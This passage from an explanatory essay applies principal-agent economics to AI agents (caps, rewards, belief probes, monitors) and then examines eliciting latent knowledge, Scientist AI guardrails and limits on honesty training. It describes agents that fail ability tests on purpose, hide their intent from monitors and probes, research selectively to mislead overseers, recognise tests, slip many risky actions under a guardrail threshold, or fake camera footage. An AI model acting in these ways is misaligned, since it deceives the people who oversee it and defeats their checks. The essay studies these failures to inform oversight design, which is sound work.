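The first term covers the orders the cap doesn't affect, on which the agent overspends by b. The second covers those the cap does affect, including expensive ones on which the agent now spends too little. Averaged over the two possible agents, the loss is 0.02c − 0.0027 + (1 − c)³/3. This is smallest when (1 − c)² = 0.02, which gives a cap of about £8,590 and a loss of 0.0154.

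Bergemann and colleagues prove a general version. If b̄ is the average bias and σ² its variance, the best cap is

c = 1 − √(b̄² + σ²)

as long as no possible bias is larger than the cap. They also prove that the firm can't do better by offering the agent a choice of limits. The firm would like to give the loyal agent a loose cap and the biased one a tight cap, but the biased agent would simply ask for the loose one.

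### Fitting the cap to the bias or to the belief

If the firm can read the agent's bias perfectly but not its beliefs, it leaves the loyal agent uncapped and loses nothing on it. The best cap for the biased agent is 1 − 0.2, or £8,000, which leaves a loss of 0.04 × 0.6 + (0.008 + 0.008)/3 = 0.0293. The average loss over the two agents is 0.0147, only 5% less than the firm loses without reading anything.

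Knowing the agent's bias helps the firm so little because the cap affects only orders for which the right amount is above £6,000. On cheaper orders, the agent still overspends by £2,000.

If the firm instead reads the agent's belief about θ before the agent orders, it can place the order itself and lose nothing. It could also leave the ordering to the agent and set the cap at θ each time. The biased agent would then spend exactly the right amount, as would the loyal one. So a cap fitted to the bias leaves a loss of 0.0147, while a cap fitted to the belief leaves none. (An agent that might want to spend too little would need a minimum as well.)

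However, the reading has no value for this order if the firm reads the belief only after the chairs arrive and can neither return them nor penalise the agent. The firm is then left with the cap it set in advance and a loss of 0.0154.

A test of ability can sometimes replace reading the agent's bias. Suppose the biased agent is less capable than the loyal one, though still able to spend up to £8,000. The loyal agent can prove its ability and earn a loose cap, and the biased agent can't fake the proof, so the firm can cut its loss to 0.0147 without reading the bias. If the biased agent is the more capable one, it can fail the test on purpose and claim the loose cap. Bergemann and colleagues show that testing is then no better than using a single cap.

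### Rewards in place of limits

A firm that can reward or penalise the agent can use a belief it reads after the fact. Suppose it penalises the agent by nine times the squared gap between what it spent and what it believed was right. The agent then maximises

−(a − θ − b)² − 9(a − θ)²

and the best it can do is to overspend by b/10. The biased agent overspends by £200 instead of £2,000, for a loss of 0.0004, and the average over both agents is 0.0002. A heavier penalty would bring the loss closer to zero. The firm never needs to know which agent it has.

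With rewards, knowing the bias is just as useful. If the firm knows b, it can add a reward of −2ba, which works like a tax on spending. The agent's total payoff is then

−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba = −(a − θ)² − b² − 2bθ

The agent can't change the last two terms, so it does best by choosing a = θ. The loss is zero, and the firm doesn't need to know θ. If the firm doesn't know the bias either, it can still correct for the average bias of 0.1. The loyal agent then underspends by £1,000 and the biased one overspends by the same amount, so the loss is 0.01.

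| What the firm reads | What it can do | Average loss | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.0200 | £1,414 |
| Nothing | Set one cap | 0.0154 | £1,243 |
| Nothing | Tax spending to correct the average bias | 0.0100 | £1,000 |
| The bias | Fit the cap to the bias | 0.0147 | £1,211 |
| The bias | Tax spending to correct that bias | 0 | £0 |
| The belief, before the order | Place the order, or cap spending at θ | 0 | £0 |
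| The belief, after the order | Penalise the squared gap with weight 9 | 0.0002 | £141 |
| The belief, after the order | Nothing beyond the cap it set earlier | 0.0154 | £1,243 |

The value of reading an agent's belief or its bias depends on what the firm can do next. If the firm can only set caps, reading the belief is worth about twenty times as much as reading the bias, but if it can offer rewards, reading either one is enough.

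Knowing the agent's bias would also be more valuable if the firm could replace the agent. If the firm can swap a biased agent once for another drawn at random, and fits the cap to whichever agent it ends up with, it ends up with a biased agent only a quarter of the time and its loss falls to 0.0073. But copies of the same AI model will probably share a bias, so the firm would need a different model.

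The system reading the agent might be another AI with its own bias. Bergemann and colleagues consider a monitor that sees the agent's bias and sets the agent's rewards. A monitor with bias w sets them so that the agent spends θ + w, and the firm loses w². If w is above 0.124, the firm would do better to set one cap itself, without the monitor.

They also find a way around this for a firm that knows only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. The monitor must choose from a list of reward schedules, each designed for a particular bias in the agent and permitting two extreme actions. If the monitor picks the wrong schedule, the agent will sometimes take an extreme action, which costs the monitor more than it could gain by misreporting. The scheme is fragile, because a monitor that honestly misjudges the agent's bias by 0.05 would trigger an extreme action on 5% of orders.

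### More orders than the firm can check

Firms delegate partly because they don't have time to make every decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control, which depends on who has the information. They list overload among the reasons subordinates end up with effective control. A firm that could read any of its agents' beliefs would still need time to act on what it read.

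*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) examines a principal who can verify an agent's information at a cost. If the cost is low enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The agent can spend freely up to a threshold, and if it needs much more, it can request an audit and receive the right amount. Auditing every case is never best, however low the cost.

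Suppose reading the belief behind an order costs the firm 0.005, in the same units as its loss. The firm could read the belief behind every order, or it could let the agent spend up to £1,000 unchecked and read its belief only when the agent says the right amount is above £1,700. The second policy would check 83% of orders and reduce the total cost per order from 0.005 to about 0.0044. The firm saves by accepting errors on orders too small for the errors to matter much.

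Real institutions use rules like this. Halac and Yared mention company divisions that can ask headquarters to raise their budgets, and governments that can exceed deficit limits in an emergency. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe how members of the World Trade Organization can set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but must show that circumstances justify going above it.

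Random checks can reduce the work further if the firm can penalise the agent. A penalty with weight 90 on one order in ten gives the agent the same incentive, on average, as one with weight 9 on every order. This works only if the agent cannot tell which orders the firm will check, and frontier models have become good at recognising tests.

### Hidden actions and unasked questions

The firm can penalise a gap between the agent's beliefs and its actions only if it can see the actions. It can see what the agent spent, but it might not see that the agent showed one supplier the other suppliers' bids. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a principal who can measure the state but not the action can reward an agent for reporting its beliefs accurately, but not for behaving well. Reading the agent's beliefs might expose the leak, but only if the firm thought to ask about it.

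Readings may also be vague. Suppose the firm can learn only whether the right amount is above or below £5,000. If it places the order itself, it will spend £2,500 or £7,500, for a loss of 0.0208, which is worse than leaving the order to the agent under a single cap. If it instead lets the agent order and uses the reading to choose between caps of £3,590 and £8,590, the loss falls to 0.0109. Even this vague reading is more useful for setting a cap than perfect knowledge of the bias.

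Probes also make mistakes. If the probe's typical random error is more than £1,243, the firm would do better with the single cap than by spending whatever the probe indicates. A penalty after the fact is less sensitive to such errors. An agent that can't predict them still does best by overspending by b/10. But if the agent knows the probe reads £1,000 too high, it can spend about £900 more than it otherwise would.

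These calculations also assume that a firm that knows θ knows what to do, because θ is defined as the right amount for the firm to spend. That amount depends on both facts about chairs and what the firm wants. A real reading of the agent's beliefs might show that it expects a supplier's chairs to last six years and one in five of its deliveries to be late. The firm would still have to decide whether that is a good bargain. This is manageable for chairs, but if an agent proposes to reorganise the firm's whole supply chain, the firm might read every consequence the agent predicts and still not know which plan it prefers.

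The firm also has to know which beliefs to read. If the agent chooses a warranty as well as a price, reading its belief about the price does not prevent a bad warranty. A bias reading has an advantage here because one preference can affect many decisions. But if the firm can only set caps, a bias reading saves only 0.0008 per order, so it would have to cover about twenty orders to save as much as reading one belief in time to act on it. If the firm can tax spending, one reading of a stable bias corrects every later order that the bias affects in the same way.

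### Rewards the agent does not care about

Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards to an AI agent are free to give and unlimited in size. They mean the rewards that developers use in training and the permissions that a user grants or withholds. A firm that buys a finished agent has little control over its training, and the agent may be indifferent to anything else the firm offers.

If the agent cares about the firm's rewards only a tenth as much as the firm thinks, the penalty with weight 9 works like one with weight 0.9, and the loss rises from 0.0002 to 0.0055. The tax on spending then removes only a tenth of the bias and leaves a loss of 0.0162, which is more than the loss under the single cap.

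The firm can correct the penalty without knowing exactly how much the agent cares, because a heavier penalty always brings spending closer to θ. A tax, however, has to be the right size. If it is twice that size, the biased agent will spend £2,000 too little instead of £2,000 too much.

But a heavy penalty for acting against its beliefs also gives an agent a reason to change what the probe reads. Bergemann and colleagues cite work showing that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach it to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. A probe could fail in the same way. The loss of 0.0002 depends on the firm still being able to read the agent's beliefs while using them to penalise it.

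### Agents who choose what to learn

So far we have assumed that the agent learns the right amount whatever the firm does. In practice, an agent decides how many suppliers to compare and which reviews to read. Aghion and Tirole conclude that giving an agent more effective control encourages initiative but reduces the principal's own control. A principal that reads the agent's beliefs and overrules it takes back some of that control, so the agent may stop looking for information.

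Whether the agent stops depends on what it hopes to gain. In the chair example it has no reason to, because learning θ is worth 1/12 to the agent whether it places the order or the firm does. A biased agent would rather the firm spend the right amount than guess. But suppose the agent searches to find a supplier it likes. If the search costs it 3 and an order from that supplier is worth 5 to it, it will search. If the firm will overrule it half the time, the order is worth only 2.5 on average, so the agent won't search. The firm then reads the beliefs of an agent that has learned nothing, spends £5,000 and loses 0.083, over five times what it would have lost with a cap and without reading the agent's beliefs.

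*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) shows that a principal can gain by choosing an agent who disagrees with it. In the paper's simplest example, an agent gets 1 for choosing the correct one of two policies and 0 otherwise, and it can learn which is correct at a cost. An agent that is 90% sure will pay at most 0.1 to find out, while one that is 50% sure will pay up to 0.5. A principal with a strong opinion may therefore do better with an undecided agent than with one that shares its opinion. When agents can also choose what kind of information to gather, the best agent leans the same way as the principal, but less strongly.

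They also summarise Szalay's (2005) result that forbidding a safe choice can push an agent to learn more. For example, a firm could forbid orders of around £5,000, so that the agent has to find out whether to spend a lot or a little. Such a rule can help even if the agent has no bias.

An agent that expects the firm to read its beliefs might also choose what to learn based on what it wants the firm to find. It could search a hundred reviews of one supplier's chairs for faults and read no reviews of its favourite supplier's chairs. The firm could then read only true beliefs and still order from the wrong supplier. To notice the problem, the firm would have to read what the agent had and hadn't looked into. It's unclear how far this applies to today's AI agents, which don't find research tiring, though training that rewards quick answers could similarly discourage them from doing it.

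### When knowing the bias does harm

Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, show that when an agent only gives advice and the firm can't check it, in many cases both sides do better if the agent's conflict of interest, or bias, stays hidden. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, restate the conditions for one such case: the state is uniformly distributed, losses are quadratic, the firm doesn't know the direction of the bias, and the bias isn't too large.

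A variation on the chair example shows why. Suppose the agent wants to spend either £2,000 too much or £2,000 too little, with equal probability. The firm places the order, and the agent can only tell it to spend "a lot" or "a little".

If the firm doesn't know whether the agent wants to overspend or underspend, "a lot" is fairly informative. An agent that wants to overspend says "a lot" whenever the right amount is above £3,000, and one that wants to underspend says it whenever the right amount is above £7,000. The firm spends £7,100 after hearing "a lot" and £2,900 after hearing "a little", for a loss of 0.039.

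Suppose the agent now has to disclose that it wants to overspend. The firm then spends less when it hears "a lot", so the agent says it more often. They reach an equilibrium only when the agent says "a lot" for everything above £1,000 and the firm spends £5,500 in response. The loss rises to 0.061 and, by symmetry, is the same for an agent that wants to underspend.

The harm comes from the agent's reaction to disclosure. If the firm had read the bias in secret, the agent would have kept its original £3,000 threshold, the firm would have known how to interpret the agent's advice, and the loss would have been 0.031. A firm that probes its agent for bias may therefore do better if the agent doesn't know about the probe. A firm that can read the agent's belief directly avoids the problem because it doesn't need the agent's advice.

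Li and Liu study an agent that can stay silent but can't lie, and that may know nothing. If the firm knows that the agent wants it to spend more, it takes silence as a sign that the right amount is low, which is a mistake when the agent has nothing to report. Disclosing the agent's bias therefore hurts when the bias is small and the agent is unlikely to be informed, but helps when the agent always knows the answer. Reading the agent's beliefs would solve this problem, since the firm could see whether a silent agent was ignorant or hiding something.

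Bergemann and colleagues report a third way in which less uncertainty about bias can do harm. They compare training methods that produce agents with the same average bias but different amounts of variation around it, spread evenly on both sides. When the firm uses the best cap, a small increase in the variance changes its loss at the rate

c − 2b̄

where c is the best cap and b̄ the average bias. If the cap is less than twice the average bias, this is negative, and more uncertainty reduces the loss.

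Suppose one method always produces an agent that overspends by £4,000. With the best cap, the loss is 0.0747. Another method is equally likely to produce an agent that overspends by £3,000 or one that overspends by £5,000, and the loss with the best cap is only 0.0726. The second loss is smaller because the cap limits the damage done by the worse agent, while the firm benefits in full from the better one.

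A firm can still benefit from reading a particular agent's bias. Once the second method has produced an agent, reading its bias and adjusting the cap reduces the firm's average loss further, to 0.0687. Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean low variance in bias, and suggest that probes contribute to it. But making agents' biases more alike is different from finding out one agent's bias, and only the former can raise the firm's loss here.

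### Substitutes in control, complements in value

Bergemann and colleagues call alignment and interpretability substitutes in control because the best cap depends only on b̄² + σ², the square of the agent's average bias plus the variance of that bias. An agent that is certain to overspend by £1,414 should therefore have the same cap as one that is equally likely to overspend by £2,000 or not at all. To give an agent more freedom, a developer can either reduce its average bias or make its bias more predictable.

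Reducing an agent's average bias and removing uncertainty about its bias are complements, since progress on either makes progress on the other more useful. Suppose an agent's bias averages £2,000 but may be £1,000 higher or lower. Removing the uncertainty reduces the firm's loss from 0.0332 to 0.0293, a gain of about 0.004. If the average bias is only £1,000, removing the same uncertainty reduces the loss from 0.0154 to 0.0087, a gain of about 0.007. The gain is larger because the better-aligned agent has a looser cap, so its conduct depends more on what it wants.

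The complementarity comes from the cap. Without a cap, the firm's loss is b̄² + σ², and removing the uncertainty reduces the loss by 0.01 in both cases.

The cap also changes which agent a developer should try to build. In one illustration, Bergemann and colleagues assume that training methods that lower an agent's average bias also make its bias less predictable. A developer that planned to give the agent complete freedom would choose an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. A developer that could set the best cap would choose an average of about 0.28 and accept a standard deviation of 0.20, because the cap would limit the harm if the agent's bias turned out to be large.

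## Safety proposals that rely on an AI's beliefs and not its goals

In the economic examples, a firm that read its agent's belief before placing an order avoided the whole loss without learning whom the agent favoured. Some proposals for making powerful AI safe rest on a similar idea. People would ask what an AI expects its actions to lead to, and refuse permission whenever the expected outcome is bad. This works only if the AI answers honestly about things people can't check.

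### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced this problem with a story about an AI that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The AI uses a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI then carries out the sequence of actions whose predicted footage the second model scores highest.

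Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted footage would still look perfect, so the AI could choose that sequence as readily as one that keeps the diamond safe. Extra cameras would help only until the AI found a plan that got around those too.

Yet the predictor must in some sense have inferred that someone would tamper with the camera, or it couldn't have predicted the footage that followed. Christiano and colleagues want to train it to use what it has inferred to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Truth probes are one attempt at this.

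### Two reporters

A reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation, would give the answers. The obvious way to train the reporter is on situations simple enough for people to know the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well in that training.

The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The translator locates the diamond in that representation and reports which description fits. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

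| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first two situations correctly but not the third, so they can't tell from the training examples which reporter they have. If they mislabel even a few examples, the human simulator fits the training labels better, because it copies their mistakes.

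Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to favour the translator, such as penalising reporters that need a lot of computation. But translating gets harder as the predictor grows more complex, while imitating a person doesn't, so the simulator may need less computation than the translator if the predictor is complex enough. They found no method that worked in the worst case, though Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that one exists.

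### Why honest answers might be enough

If researchers solved this problem, people could learn beforehand what each action would lead to and refuse the harmful ones. They would not need to know what the agent wanted, because a goal can hurt people only through what the agent does to pursue it. Christiano and colleagues stress that their questions concern plain facts about the outside world, not what the AI is "trying" to do. If the diamond's owner learns that a plan ends with the diamond gone, the owner can reject it without understanding how the theft works.

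The argument also applies to the agent's own later conduct, because that conduct is one of the consequences of giving it access. Before giving a purchasing agent access to its bank account, a firm could ask whether the agent will ever pay an invoice that the firm would have rejected. If the honest answer is yes, the firm can refuse access, whether the cause would be disloyalty or carelessness.

People would still have to judge whether the consequences are good, which is hard for plans that reach far into the future. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people could avoid most of this difficulty by judging only the near future. A person could compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow, such as one who had dinner and one who went without, and choose which of them should make the next decision. That version would choose among versions for the following day, and so on. Later versions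 would understand things that today's person can't, so they could judge the longer-term effects. This proposal is a rough sketch and assumes that an AI can keep people safe while it carries out complicated plans.

Proponents don't claim that honest answers would remove every danger. An AI trained to choose plans that people approve of might still behave well during training and seek power afterwards. A veto also can't stop an agent that can act without asking for approval.

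### A predictor with nothing to gain

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes putting the questions to a separate system, called Scientist AI, that has no goals of its own. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares Scientist AI to the laws of physics, which determine what happens without preferring any outcome.

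*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design, which begins by rewriting the training data to separate facts from claims. Direct measurements and proven theorems are recorded as facts, but most other text is recorded as something someone said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe, which becomes evidence that the company said this but not proof that the product is safe.

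To explain such a record, the predictor must also consider whether the claim is true. People can then ask either whether the product is safe or whether someone would say it is. The two questions are meant to separate the translator's answer from the simulator's.

The predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would give to each statement after starting from neutral assumptions and taking in all the data. Training never rewards it for what happens when people act on its answers. If it did, a predictor might learn to make its own forecasts come true, for example by predicting a shortage so that panic buying causes one. Bengio and colleagues call training without such rewards "consequence-invariant".

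Developers could then use the predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems. Suppose a coding agent wants to install a software patch, and the harm to avoid is an outage. The predictor estimates the probability of an outage with and without the patch, and the guardrail calculates

added risk = logit(probability with the patch) − logit(probability without it)

where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. A patch that raises the probability from 1% to 2% has an added risk of about 0.70. The guardrail blocks any action whose added risk reaches a chosen threshold.

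### Withholding knowledge without saying anything false

Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a full solution to the elicitation problem, which would make an AI report everything it knows. He sorts the predictor's answers into "true", "false" and "unknown". He expects that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor may still answer "unknown" about something it has worked out, but won't confidently assert something false. If the guardrail blocks an action whenever the answer is "unknown", withheld knowledge could make it block safe actions but not allow dangerous ones. In the vault example, the predictor might fail to reveal a theft, but it wouldn't tell the owner that the diamond was safe.

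Nobody can say for certain whether a patch will cause an outage, so Bengio proposes asking whether the probability of an outage, given the data, lies between two numbers, such as 1% and 2%. That question has a definite answer, even if working it out takes more computing power than anyone has, so the same argument applies.

All this depends on the predictor and the owner meaning the same thing by "the diamond is in the vault". If the predictor came to treat it as meaning "people would say the diamond is in the vault", it would again be answering as a human simulator. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely, because one statement about the diamond has to fit measurements, paraphrases and conflicting reports, and the ordinary meaning is probably the simplest one that fits. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by comparing the predictor's answers to the two forms of question.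 In the talk, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that meanings would drift.

The guarantee also holds only in a limit that real systems approach but don't reach. A predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare questions. These errors might hardly matter if questions were chosen at random, but an agent looking for a plan that gets past the guardrail would tend to find them. Bengio says developers will need to design agents so that they don't exploit the guardrail's weaknesses.

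### The odds of training a dangerous predictor

Even a training process that never rewards steering the world might produce a predictor that does so by chance. Bengio and colleagues bound that probability. Call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the chance of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount. At any point in training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

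R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with similar training error. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

The proof takes a few lines once C and R are given, but nobody can calculate either directly, and the argument that both are small is informal. Steering people towards a serious harm takes many coordinated errors, so few predictors should make them all. For example, suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each of them. If each error were made by 1% of predictors, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

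That figure is only illustrative, as the paper acknowledges, and it probably greatly understates the danger. A predictor might approve all 10,000 replies because it wrongly believed that flattery is harmless. The argument is therefore much weaker for harms that a single shared mistake could cause.

The paper is theoretical and specifies what rewriting the training data must achieve, but it doesn't give a finished method. It also leaves open whether the data would contain enough information to recognise a given danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest that retraining an existing language model with their objective could give some evidence on whether the approach improves safety and accuracy, though the full design would not start from such a model.

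### A limit on training for honesty

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee an honest AI. Their main example is an AI weather reporter that answers questions after reading measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers see the same measurements, so they can check its answers about temperature but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. The AI may still have a good idea whether the sun was shining, because sunshine affects the temperature.

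An answer is honest, by their definition, if it is the one the AI considers most probable. During training, an evaluator rewards the AI for giving the answer that the evaluator considers most probable. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The evaluator is always right during training, but would be wrong in at least one situation outside it.
- The training method may produce any agent that earns the highest possible reward in training, with no preference among them.
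- The AI and its developers describe the world using the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would conclude, whatever the agent itself believes.

An agent could aim to give the most probable answer or to match the evaluator's answer. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training, so the same answers achieve both goals. An agent that aims only to match the evaluator therefore gets the highest possible reward, and the training method may produce it. The two goals lead to different answers once the evaluator is wrong. For example, the wind gauge might jam at "no wind", and the AI might learn of this when the evaluator doesn't. An honest agent would then estimate the wind from the other measurements, but an agent that matches the evaluator would answer "no wind".

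The assumption about shared variables makes the developers' task easier than it really is, so the result holds even if the AI thinks in the same concepts as humans. But the theorem shows only that a dishonest agent is possible, not that it is likely. In practice, training methods may favour honest agents, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn.

More worryingly, Friedl and colleagues also proved that if an AI can predict the mistakes its evaluators make during training, then under some further technical conditions every agent that earns the highest possible reward will repeat those mistakes, even when it knows they are wrong. This result may matter more in practice because human evaluators do make predictable mistakes, although real agents rarely earn the highest possible reward.

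Both results concern training that depends only on what the agent does. An honest agent and one that matches the evaluator can give identical answers in training, but they probably arrive at them differently, since the second has to work out what the evaluator will think. A training method that also used the agents' internals could select the honest one, and the theorem would not apply to that method. Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on using interpretability to provide feedback.

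A safety method that relies on an AI's beliefs and not its goals may be possible, but it might not work. A truth probe may track what people would conclude instead of what the agent believes, and an agent trained against a probe may learn to produce false readings.

Friedl and colleagues write that their results apply to Scientist AI too. This is less clear for the 2026 design, whose training objective must have a single best solution, the Bayesian posterior. Such an objective would favor a predictor that reports the posterior over one that reports what people would conclude. But Bengio and colleagues list the single best solution as a requirement, and developers would have to meet it using only data that someone can observe. If they couldn't, the theorem's conditions might still hold.

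### Deciding what counts as harm

Someone would still have to decide which outcomes to forbid. Bengio thinks society should define harm, preferably through democratic decisions. He and his colleagues concede that a definition in which a powerful optimiser could find no loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

They reply that their definition can be imperfect because it affects only what the guardrail blocks, not what goals the predictor learns. The predictor can also evaluate a vague definition under several interpretations, which lets the guardrail err on the side of blocking.

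This works better for the predictor than for the agent it is checking, because a purchasing agent that wants to favour a supplier has a reason to look for loopholes and the predictor has none.

The threshold also lets small risks add up. Suppose the probability of a disaster is one in 10,000, and the guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of disaster by 0.1 or more, which is an increase of about 10.5% in the odds. An agent could take fifty actions that each fall just below this threshold, and if their effects accumulate, the odds of disaster rise almost 150-fold, to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving the agent a total risk budget for all its actions. But a strict budget would also block more useful work, and blocking an action isn't always safe. For example, an agent managing a power cut may do more harm by waiting.

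### Knowing what to ask

People can't list every trick an agent might use, but Christiano and colleagues argue that they can instead ask whether the ordinary explanation for what they see is correct. An honest "no" to that question would be enough to reject the agent's plan. If people on camera look healthy, the ordinary explanation is that they are healthy and the camera works, which would be false if someone had hired actors or played a recording. Similarly, if someone replaced a chair with an identical one, the explanation that it looks the same because nobody has touched it would be false, however advanced the method of replacing it.

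A firm could do the same with a purchasing agent. Asking "Did this supplier win because you compared the offers fairly?" covers leaked bids, skipped comparisons and invented quotes, even if the firm hasn't thought of any of them.

Some changes don't contradict any explanation people already have. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines in someone's brain that influence which number they pick at random. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as an answer, because people have no more detailed explanation for the choice that could turn out to be false. They treat subtle manipulation as a separate problem.

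Knowing the agent's goals would help here. An agent with a hidden aim can pick whichever plan best serves that aim among those that pass the firm's questions. A firm that knew its agent favoured a certain supplier would ask detailed questions about that supplier's contracts. Without that knowledge, it would have to ask equally detailed questions about every supplier's prices, warranties and delivery terms.

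### Agents that are wrong about themselves

An agent can honestly report what it expects to do and still be wrong. In AISI's replays, Claude Mythos 5 carried on with an attack that it usually called harmful when asked. That answer was a judgement about the attack rather than a forecast of the model's actions, but a forecast from the same model might have been just as poor a guide to what it would do. A forecast may also hold only for the character the model is playing when asked. Even a correct forecast can go out of date when the agent learns something new or its developer retrains it.

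Christiano and colleagues point out that any agent that plans far ahead has to consider, at least implicitly, what it will do later. An agent that splits an order for chairs into three batches presumably expects to place the second and third. The researchers are less sure that people can expect good answers to complicated conditional questions about the future.

A firm can reduce the problem by asking the agent for a new forecast of its behavior before each important step, so that no forecast has to stay accurate for long. It could also use a separate predictor, such as Scientist AI, which would base its forecasts on evidence about the agent instead of the agent's self-knowledge. But the predictor may have little information about how the agent behaves in situations nobody has observed.

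A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a supplier has a 20% chance of running out of chairs if nobody makes a forecast. If customers hear a forecast of q, they order early, and the chance becomes 0.2 + 0.5q. A forecast of 20% would be wrong, because the real chance would be 30%. Only a forecast of 40% would be correct. Bengio and colleagues require a released forecast to be consistent with its own effects in this way.

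Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if announced. If a predictor announces that a supplier will go bankrupt, customers may leave and cause the bankruptcy. If it announces that the supplier will survive, they may stay and keep the supplier in business. Whoever chooses between these forecasts is therefore choosing what happens to the supplier. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to software that is separate from the predictor and follows explicit, audited rules.

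When an agent predicts its own behavior, its predictions are harder to separate from its choices. A purchasing agent might honestly predict that it will stop looking for cheaper suppliers if the firm blocks its order. The prediction may be true, but only because the agent will make it true, and it works as a threat even though it is honest.

### What an agent's forecasts reveal about its goals

The veto argument was meant to work without any knowledge of an agent's goals, but reading the agent's beliefs about its own future actions reveals much about those goals. "The delivery will be late" is a belief about the world. "I will order from supplier B tomorrow" is also a belief, but if the agent holds it because it has already decided to place the order, reading the belief reveals its plan.

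Conditional forecasts reveal more. If the agent expects that it would choose supplier B even if supplier A were cheaper, it has a disposition to favour B. The firm could also ask what the agent would do if B's quality fell, if B changed owners, or if nobody were checking. Enough honest and accurate answers would narrow down what the agent wants just as watching it in all those situations would, without the firm having to let it place bad orders.

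Even a complete set of these forecasts would only describe what the agent would do, so it wouldn't identify a final preference with certainty. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified would remain. A firm that only wants to block bad orders can accept this ambiguity.

The bigger gap is that a forecast covers only the situation in the question, whereas knowing a goal can help the firm predict what the agent will do in a situation nobody has thought of. The agent may also have no forecast to give. If it has never considered how it would draft a ten-year contract, it may honestly answer that it doesn't know, and the firm will have to decide whether to let it draft one anyway.
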